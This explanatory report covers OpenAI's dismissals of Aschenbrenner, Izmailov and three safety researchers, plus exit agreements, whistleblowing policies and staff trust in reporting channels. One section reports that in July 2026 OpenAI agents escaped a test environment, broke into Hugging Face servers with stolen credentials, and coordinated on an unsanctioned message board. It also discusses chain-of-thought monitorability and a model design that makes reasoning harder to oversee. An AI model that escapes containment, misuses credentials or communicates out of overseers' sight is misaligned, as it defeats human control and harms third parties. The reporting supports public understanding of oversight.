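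Sending the memo to directors carried little risk, and they were the people best placed to make a chief executive spend more on security. The best defence of the company's reaction, suggested by Patel, is that Aschenbrenner went outside the normal chain of command. Managers have some reason to want to hear about problems first, but OpenAI's directors had at least once learned something important only because an employee went to them. *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, recounts how an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board.

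The dates make it doubtful that Aschenbrenner's "major security incident" was the hack of early 2023, although Fortune (2024) wrote that the hack led him to send the memo. In a statement to the Times, quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI said that it had dealt with the hack and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says that he was already working there when he wrote the memo, and that the incident came a few weeks later. If both are right, there was another incident that nobody has publicly identified. Where he mentions the incident, the transcript of Patel's interview once linked to an item, but a footnote now says that this was not the incident he meant. The Times reported that he had alluded to the hack on a podcast, so the newspaper may have treated two events as one.

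### The questioning and the dismissal

According to Aschenbrenner, the events leading to his dismissal began when a lawyer took him aside for a chat that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything the human brain can do. The lawyer also asked how much security AGI would need, whether the government should be involved, whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the November crisis. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and dismissed him. He says the company had gone through all his digital records from his time there, and "that's when they found the leak".

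If he has the order right, OpenAI was investigating him before it knew about the document that became the official reason, whereas a leak investigation usually starts with a known leak. But he may not know what started the inquiry. The company had just been through a crisis that played out largely in the press, so it could have been looking for the source of another leak, in which case it was reasonable to ask what he did that week. It is much harder to see how his opinion on the government's role in AI, or the loyalty of a whole team, would help find a leaker. OpenAI has not said why it opened the investigation.

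He says the company made two further complaints. One was that he had been unforthcoming, because at first he couldn't remember who had received the document, only that he had discussed its ideas with some outside researchers. He had spent a day on it more than six months earlier, so he could plausibly have forgotten, although an investigator could not have known at the time whether the lapse was honest. The other complaint, about policy, was that he had told a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. The company also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months before.

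On 12 April 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) summarised The Information's report on the dismissals. That report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and said it was "not clear" what the two men had leaked. It also noted that these were among the first staffing changes to surface since Altman had regained his board seat in March, after a board-led investigation had exonerated him. Silicon UK, also citing The Information, added that an internal investigation had preceded the dismissals. The timing is equally consistent with revenge on Sutskever's side and with the company having spent the winter looking for leakers.

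Some later retellings go further than the evidence. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had fired both men for allegedly leaking to journalists. But according to Aschenbrenner, when employees pressed the company for details, it told them he had shared a document with three outside researchers.

### The two accounts compared

The document behind the alleged leak was separate from the security memo. The memo criticised OpenAI's defences, and Aschenbrenner gave it to colleagues, company leaders and directors. The other document contained ideas about preparing for AGI, and he sent it to people outside the company. Patel briefly confused the two during the interview, and Aschenbrenner corrected him.

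| Disputed point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, in public |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the shared document | His own ideas on safety and security, with sensitive details removed | Internal information; no public explanation of which part was secret |
| Whether sharing such drafts was normal | "Totally normal" at the time | No specific answer |
| Whether he got a warning for the board memo | Yes, an official one | No specific answer |
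| Whether the memo caused the dismissal | It turned a second warning into a dismissal | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" |

OpenAI has also said that it disagrees with many of the claims he has made since he left. Goldman reports that the disagreement covers both the company's security and the circumstances of his departure. An empty answer in the table therefore means that OpenAI has not publicly said which of his statements are false, not that it has admitted they are true.

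#### What was in the shared document

Aschenbrenner describes the document as a brainstorm about the "preparedness, safety, and security measures" the world would need on the way to AGI. He dates it to a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, which puts it before the November crisis. He says he checked it for anything sensitive before sharing it and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to some internal slides remained, but it did not work for outsiders.

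He says that when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a single line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and the lack of timelines for preparedness. He replies that this was hardly a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon, which runs to 2027, and Altman said similar things all the time. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also notes that OpenAI had published its aim of solving alignment in four years.

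This argument is good but not conclusive. A company's own estimate of when it will build AGI would interest a competitor more than a team's deadline for solving a research problem. The part about preparedness might have embarrassed OpenAI, if it described how the company was really planning. Still, neither half of the line would help anyone steal a model or train a better one. If this was the most sensitive passage in the document, the leak was minor. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was, because the document has never become public and the only description of OpenAI's objection comes from the man it dismissed.

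His redactions show that he thought about confidentiality and tried to respect it. They also show that he knew the original contained secret information and that he alone decided what to remove. A lab can fairly want to make that decision itself.

#### Whether sharing such drafts was normal

Aschenbrenner says that people at OpenAI shared safety ideas with outside researchers for feedback "all the time". He has since discussed his dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues, and says they all thought it "insane". He doesn't name them, and people who stay in touch with a dismissed colleague are likely to be sympathetic. He shared an ordinary Google Doc from his OpenAI account, where any investigator could find it, and this is better evidence because someone who thought he was doing something forbidden would probably have been more careful.

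That shows what he believed about the rules, which may differ from what the rules were. A common practice can still break a written policy that nobody enforces. OpenAI could largely settle the point by publishing its autumn 2023 policy and saying what happened to other employees who sent drafts outside the company. Comparing his treatment with theirs would also help in deciding whether the dismissal was retaliation (see "How to tell a security reason from retaliation").

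Goldman interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Aschenbrenner or worked in his circles, and their opinions of him were mixed. One OpenAI researcher recalled that he was willing to annoy his superiors "to a degree I found alarming". Several described a holiday party at which he allegedly told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had, and two said they had overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny it. If the story is true, Aschenbrenner was more casual with secrets than his account of the redactions suggests. But Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal, so it can't justify a decision that OpenAI has never explained in detail.

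#### Whether the board memo caused the dismissal

Aschenbrenner says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. He explained to Patel that this meant the warning already on his record. By his account, the company treated the shared document as a second offence, which prompted the dismissal, but he would have kept his job if he had never sent the memo to the board. He does not claim that the memo was the only reason, as some headlines suggest.

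OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Her statement is most naturally read as directly contradicting his account. Both could be true if OpenAI had no objection to his concerns and punished him only for going around his managers, but that would be a weak distinction, since he raised the concerns by going to the board. The statement leaves open whether he had a warning on file and, if so, whether it made the penalty heavier. His personnel file or a dismissal letter would probably answer both questions, but neither is public.

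Other frictions may have mattered more than either document. Aschenbrenner says he pressed OpenAI's leaders to keep their public commitments and questioned whether they should work with authoritarian governments to build the infrastructure for AGI. He had also refused to sign the letter supporting Altman. He told Patel that OpenAI could reasonably have said openly that it no longer trusted him to follow the company line, and parted ways with him. If that was the real reason, the memo was one of several irritations, and the leak gave the company a convenient justification for a decision it had already made.

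His account deserves some weight because it is specific, includes unflattering admissions, and would be easy for OpenAI to rebut with documents if the quoted words were invented. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment in June 2024, and the July statement was brief. The company's silence deserves less weight because employers often refuse to discuss individual dismissals, partly for legal reasons, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

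### Pavel Izmailov

Izmailov worked on reasoning at OpenAI and had also spent time on the safety team, according to The Information. Its source said OpenAI had dismissed him for allegedly leaking. OpenAI has not publicly said what he disclosed, to whom, or how it found out. Izmailov has given no public account comparable to Aschenbrenner's interview.

Aschenbrenner's account concerns only his own document and his own questioning, and it gives no reason to think that Izmailov had anything to do with either. There is also no public record that Izmailov had complained about safety or security before his dismissal. People often treat the two cases as one, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* does, because both names appeared in the same news story. Izmailov may have leaked carelessly, deliberately or not at all, and the published evidence does not favour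 any of these possibilities. Anthropic later hired him, but this is only weak evidence in his favour, since Anthropic may have known no more about the allegation than the public does.

### Later testimony and reporting

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the superalignment team then dissolved. Fortune (2024) listed them with Aschenbrenner and two other departed researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, in a series of exits that raised doubts about OpenAI's safety work. In June, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for stronger protection for people who raise concerns. These events show that Aschenbrenner was not the only unhappy person in his part of the company, but they are not evidence about why OpenAI dismissed him.

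Aschenbrenner also told Patel that OpenAI had broken its promise to give the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured, and later reporting has supported him. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put the real figure at between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. The four accounts make Aschenbrenner somewhat more credible, at least about things that many of his colleagues could also see. But nobody else has confirmed what he says the personnel department and the lawyer told him in private.

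Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman put several of the people involved in the November crisis under oath. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified in 2026 about a pattern of behaviour that included "his resistance of board oversight". Her testimony indirectly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the company's leaders resented his going to the board. However, she was describing Altman's conduct up to November 2023, and Aschenbrenner has not said which leaders were angry with him. Toner was also explaining her own failed decision to remove Altman. The trial ended in a verdict for OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a commercial company, so the court did not need to decide why OpenAI had dismissed two researchers.

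## Contracts and company rules that restrict what employees can say

Aschenbrenner could talk about his dismissal partly because he refused to sign an exit agreement. Many others who left OpenAI before mid-2024 did sign, and the public heard very little from them. A lab can silence people this way without opening a leak investigation, because employees who expect to lose money or a job for speaking out usually censor themselves.

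### Three kinds of restriction

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids people from revealing certain information. Lab employees normally sign one when they join, and it still applies after they leave. It covers facts rather than opinions, so a former employee can call the chief executive reckless as long as she doesn't reveal confidential information to support the claim.

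A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the employer, even if it is true and relies only on public information. Employers usually ask for one when someone leaves, in exchange for severance pay or to settle a dispute. If a researcher resigns because she thinks the lab tests its models too little, a confidentiality agreement stops her from publishing the test results, and a non-disparagement agreement also stops her from saying why she resigned.

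A vague internal policy can have a similar effect without clearly forbidding anything. Suppose a lab bans "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" but doesn't say who can authorise a conversation. A researcher might want to ask a university biologist how worrying a test result is, but she has to guess whether she's allowed to, and if she's cautious she won't ask. Vagueness also lets a lab tolerate a practice for years and then punish one person for it, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner says happened to him.

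### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," she wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

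Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay. This was much harsher than an ordinary severance deal, in which the employer offers extra money for silence and someone who refuses is no worse off. Because OpenAI's units had no public market, it could also make the milder threat of letting former employees keep their units but excluding them from the sales where staff turned units into cash.

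Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of that spring's departures, he gave up equity that was 85% of his family's net worth. He could then say publicly that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, but he was still under an NDA and could share very little of the evidence. William Saunders, who had resigned from the superalignment team in February, answered "no comment" when people asked him why.

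Sam Altman responded within a day or so. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying of it, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* also reports Altman's claims that the company never used the clause and that he was unaware of it.

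Vox then published a second report, based on company documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign. Altman had signed some of the documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the threat, because a chief executive can sign a document without reading it closely, but it makes not knowing harder to excuse.

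Altman said that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, and nobody has shown that he was wrong. But the threat to take it could silence people without being carried out, because those who believed it kept quiet and gave the company no reason to act. The people best placed to test the threat were those willing to lose most of what they owned.

On 23 May OpenAI reversed its policy. It wrote to former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticise the employee either. They all still had a duty of confidentiality.

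### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

The following month 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so the list of names was itself some evidence that people there were afraid to speak. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

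- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It will give employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former employees criticise it openly over risks, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

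OpenAI could accept the first principle fairly easily, since it had just dropped its own non-disparagement terms. The fourth is much more demanding. It would let each employee decide whether the other processes had failed, and an employee who judged wrongly could make a real secret public. The signers argued for it on the grounds that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while creating many of the risks that worried them was not yet illegal. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public.

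OpenAI did not adopt the fourth principle. A spokeswoman agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and the company set up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

In July whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investment laws and pays rewards for useful tips, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to the Washington Post, which obtained their letter, they alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to those rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. This accusation was more serious than the one about non-disparagement, because employees who can't criticise the company in public can still report it to a regulator, and a consent requirement effectively prevents that too. (The section "Which disclosures the law protects" covers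 the statutes that make such terms void.) OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not usually confirm or deny investigations, so the complaint remains an allegation.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since June. He regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. He said signers were free to do so, and that the company would not enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. That promise is valuable, but a former employee still has to decide whether a complaint about, say, the company's military contracts counts as a safety concern.

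After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, Meta went to an arbitrator to enforce a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the arbitrator's emergency ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and that she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her lawyer says the ruling also stops him from promoting the book. Her case isn't mainly about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta who is considering a similar agreement has good reason to take the case seriously.

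### Where the labs stand in 2026

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began campaigning for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had already published a policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a partial one in December 2025. By June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

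The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It bases the scores on public documents and the companies' answers to its survey.

| Lab | Published policy | Internal channels | Reports to outsiders | Future of Life Institute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partial: covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anonymous line; reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Full marks for protecting reports to regulators and AI safety bodies; none for the media | 5.7 |
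| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct describes channels | Several; few public details | Full marks for safety bodies and for the media, largely on its survey answers | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes, 13 pages | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators, anonymous line | Government bodies, without telling OpenAI first; the media only in narrow cases under EU law | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct describes channels | Integrity line; a protocol for AI risks is in development | Information about outside channels; no marks for safety bodies or the media | 4.7 |
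| xAI | No | Few public details | Says staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. The institute averages the items within five categories and then averages the categories, so a single item on reporting channels can move a lab's total by 0.25 points, and only 0.3 separates Anthropic from OpenAI. OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting looks wrong, because its policy says Compliance can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. Its full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives may also be wrong, because AIWI could not find that channel in the policy. If both marks are wrong, the errors cancel out in OpenAI's total.

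xAI's low score is partly a measure of how little it has disclosed, since the institute gives no points where it has no information. Conversely, Google scores almost as well as Anthropic on a policy that outsiders can't read. No lab earned any points for measuring whether its system works or for having an outside body certify it.

#### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, as one of two kinds of concern, and a report of it can lead to a formal investigation. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days of receiving it. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

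Under the policy, an AI safety concern goes through a different process that is explicitly not a formal investigation. Compliance staff consult experts and ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This is a sensible way to handle honest technical disagreements, which an investigator can't settle by interviewing witnesses. But a researcher who is right about a danger can still fail to change the decision if executives knew about the danger and accepted the risk.

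OpenAI's rules allow employees to report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or any other authorised government body. The main text gives no similar permission to approach outside assessors, academics or journalists. OpenAI asks staff to report misconduct by colleagues, which includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. Staff can report to Global Security Investigations, among other places, so an employee can take a concern about a superior to the department that might later investigate that employee for leaking.

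The gap matters most for safety researchers who talk to outside assessors as part of their jobs. The policy doesn't specify when such a conversation becomes an unauthorised disclosure, or whether a private messaging app is acceptable for it. Both questions came up in the dismissals of autumn 2026, which some employees fear have silenced others (see "OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026").

AIWI nevertheless called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier lab. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. One improvement was giving Compliance the central role in handling reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would defend the company against the same complaints. AIWI still could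 not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives. It also found no way to appeal, and no binding language that would let employees enforce the promise not to retaliate where the law doesn't protect them.

#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Other wrongdoing falls under policies it has not published. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Kaplan would understand a technical complaint better than most compliance staff, but an employee who thinks the founders are cutting corners has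 to report it to one of them. AIWI gave Anthropic five out of ten for the impartiality of the person who receives reports.

Anthropic's policy does better on outsiders, because it appears to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring and reviewing how well staff comply with the policy, which AIWI says no other frontier lab had publicly done.

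### Whether staff know and trust these channels

The best-known survey of lab employees on this subject is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said 55% of respondents worked at companies that claim to have an internal whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it. More than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk, and none were confident that the government would understand or act on a report.

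Koch did not say how many people answered. AIWI distributed the survey through its own network and a public appeal, so the respondents may be unusually worried about their employers, which would probably exaggerate distrust. This recruitment method is less likely to explain why so few knew of a support organisation, since people who hear about a survey from a whistleblower group should know more about such groups than their colleagues. The percentages are too uncertain to compare labs or to estimate how many employees would stay silent. AIWI has begun a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six labs, and has promised a report.

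Some respondents were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a warning for doing so. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and says the company dropped him from the testing programme after he took his concerns to the board. This is only his side of the story, and he has since donated to AIWI. Still, staff who hear these two accounts may well decide not to ask what the official policy is.

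Employees also commonly stay silent at companies with no secrets of this kind. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for a 2003 study, 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss. An AI researcher's fear of speaking up is therefore weak evidence that AI labs are worse than other employers. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that engineers interviewed in technology, finance and other fields could readily identify ethical problems, but many lacked the authority or support to act on them.

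Other studies better isolate the effect of contracts. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied state laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. After the laws passed, workers posted more negative reviews of their employers online, which suggests that the agreements had been holding criticism back. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) studied agreements not to work for a competitor. Workers who turned down a competitor's offer were about as likely to cite such an agreement as a reason whether or not courts in their state would enforce it. If exit agreements work the same way, OpenAI's threat could have silenced people even if no court would have upheld it.

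Employees also have some reason to fear reporting internally. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of whistleblowers in successful cases in 2021 had gone to their employer first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures cover different groups, so they can't show how much more often people who report internally suffer retaliation. Some difference is also unavoidable, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

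### The companies' case

Labs have a strong argument for confidentiality because it lets people speak freely inside the company. A team can send a frank account of a failed training run to a thousand colleagues only if it trusts all of them to keep it private. Without that trust, managers will tell fewer people. Labs already limit what they share internally to some extent. Labenz recalled a former OpenAI employee who described secrecy so strict that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on.

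Public criticism can also reveal secrets by implication. If a departing researcher says she left because the next model failed a test for help with biological weapons, rivals learn that a new model exists, roughly how far along it is and what it can do. Harmless-sounding remarks from several former employees could together reveal even more. OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information.

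These are good reasons for a confidentiality agreement, but weak ones for a non-disparagement agreement. The researcher's remark about the test would already break a duty of confidentiality. A non-disparagement agreement also bans criticism that reveals nothing confidential, such as saying that she no longer trusts the company's leaders. Defenders of that ban usually argue that it lets both sides end a dispute, and that an employer often can't answer a former employee's accusations without disclosing private or secret information. This argument is reasonable for a dispute about pay, but much less persuasive when the accusation concerns a danger to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both largely abandoned such terms once people learned about them.

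Concern for trade secrets is also a weak reason for a vague policy. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers can design protections that don't violate trade secrets. Koch co-wrote the report, so it comes from the same campaign. Labs could still apply the idea to their own rules. A lab could name the outside assessors its researchers may talk to, the subjects that need approval and the person who gives it. Spies would learn almost nothing from such a list, and honest researchers would no longer have to guess what they are allowed to say.

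## OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after its security team investigated them. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They say they were doing their jobs, which for at least two of them meant talking to people outside the company. OpenAI has said very little about the individual accusations, so outsiders know them mainly from the people accused, and know how the investigation went mainly from the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

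### What the three were working on

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and get information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, the outside assessor, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

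Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. An outside assessor needs confidential material for this kind of work, because it has to learn how the test environment worked, what the agents could reach and why nobody stopped them sooner. Somebody at the company has to decide, often several times a day, how much of this to tell the assessor.

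All three also cared about monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A model that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers might perform better, but its reasoning would be much harder for people to check. Before joining OpenAI, the three started a position paper with researchers from several companies, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called this kind of oversight a "fragile opportunity". At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in the company's Astra-class models.

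On 1 September The Information published an article about OpenAI's then-new model, Astra. According to Free Press Journal, the article described a design that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible to humans. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from the same day about Astra's capabilities and safeguards, so the article competed with the company's own presentation of the model.

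This leak is harder to judge than most because the safety warning and the secret are almost the same information. Regulators and other researchers would want to know about the safety finding that the new design makes the model better but harder to monitor. A competitor would learn from the same finding that a particular line of research has paid off. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the source, even if the article was of legitimate public interest.

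OpenAI and the three researchers did not disagree in public about whether monitorability matters. Korbak and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and saying he wants to prevent a race towards designs that nobody can monitor. On 12 September Sam Altman also committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators with that access would no longer depend on what a company chose to send them, and safety staff could expect to work beside them every day. But in the same month OpenAI's security team was questioning three of the company's safety staff about their contacts with outsiders.

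### The phones and the Signal chats

The investigation reportedly began with the article in The Information. According to Free Press Journal's summary of the Wall Street Journal's later reporting, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of design details and tried to trace its source. OpenAI came to suspect that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. In September the security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats.

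The team reportedly found that some of the three researchers had been messaging Greenblatt with disappearing messages turned on, a Signal setting that deletes messages from both people's phones after a chosen time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI checked the phones and found the setting in chats with Greenblatt. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

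A valuable secret had reached the press, and people who knew a lot about it had been talking to an outsider with disappearing messages turned on. A security team that asked no questions would have been negligent. But the setting shows only that the messages are gone. People use it to hide leaks, but also because they work in computer security, dislike keeping old chats, or accepted a timer the other person had set.

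Disappearing messages should count less against someone the more often innocent colleagues use them. Suppose an investigator thinks, before seeing a researcher's phone, that there is a 10% chance the researcher leaked. Suppose also that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages with outside contacts. Finding the setting on the phone raises the chance to only 14% if 60% of innocent safety researchers do the same, but to 50% if just 10% do. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI could have got a rough idea of the real ones by asking how its other safety staff use Signal.

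The date someone turned the setting on would also matter a lot. Turning it on for every new chat a year earlier would suggest a habit, while turning it on the day after the company announced an inquiry would suggest concealment. Neither side has given a date.

OpenAI could also object to the chats without knowing what was in them. If a researcher discussed company work with Greenblatt on Signal, that alone might have broken OpenAI's rule against unauthorised communication channels, and without the missing messages no one could show that the discussion was harmless. If they talked only about personal matters, the company has no obvious reason to care. AI safety is a small field in which many people at labs and nonprofits know each other socially, so a chat between two of them may have nothing to do with secrets.

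The suspicion about Greenblatt also doesn't explain how The Information got the story. For chats with Greenblatt, a researcher, to be the source, someone would have had to tell him about the design, and then he or someone he told would have had to tell The Information. The public accounts don't show that this happened. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They also say they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on getting companies to agree to limits on designs that nobody can monitor.

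Their argument about motive is reasonable, though not very strong. News that one lab has gained an advantage from a less readable design makes rivals more likely to want one, which is what the three were trying to prevent. But someone else with the same worries might have leaked the story to raise the alarm, so concern about monitorability could be a reason to leak or not to. More importantly, OpenAI has not accused them in any published statement of being The Information's source. The company may have been looking for one leak and dismissed people for something else it found, as Aschenbrenner says happened to him in 2024.

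The listening device that OpenAI found in a conference room probably did not prompt the investigation, because the inquiry into the Astra article was already under way when OpenAI found it. The FBI arrested Alfozan more than a week after news of the dismissals came out, although Free Press Journal presents the arrest as coming first. Finding the device may have made executives less patient with anyone under suspicion, but that is speculation.

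### How the dismissals became public

Korbak says he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Free Press Journal dates all three dismissals to 1 October. In their letter of 8 October, the researchers say only that the dismissals happened "last week".

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Its first version reported that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, but named neither the researchers nor the organisation. It later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) traces how TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all built their articles on the Journal's.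 The five outlets' coverage that week therefore came from one piece of reporting.

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day. A spokesperson told the Journal that the three had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company's investigation had found that they mishandled such information "outside established company procedures" and broke "the trust essential to our work". OpenAI did not say what the information was about or name anyone who had received it.

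Someone gave the Journal the story and then the names. The three say they were not the source and would much rather have avoided publicity. If the source was someone inside OpenAI, the company failed to keep a sensitive personnel matter private just after dismissing people for mishandling sensitive information. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI investigated that leak too.

On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the way the company had talked about their dismissals, internally and publicly, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or greatly reducing outside auditors' access. They urged the company to keep Altman's September commitment, to avoid any development that makes frontier models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how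 employees may work with outside safety organisations.

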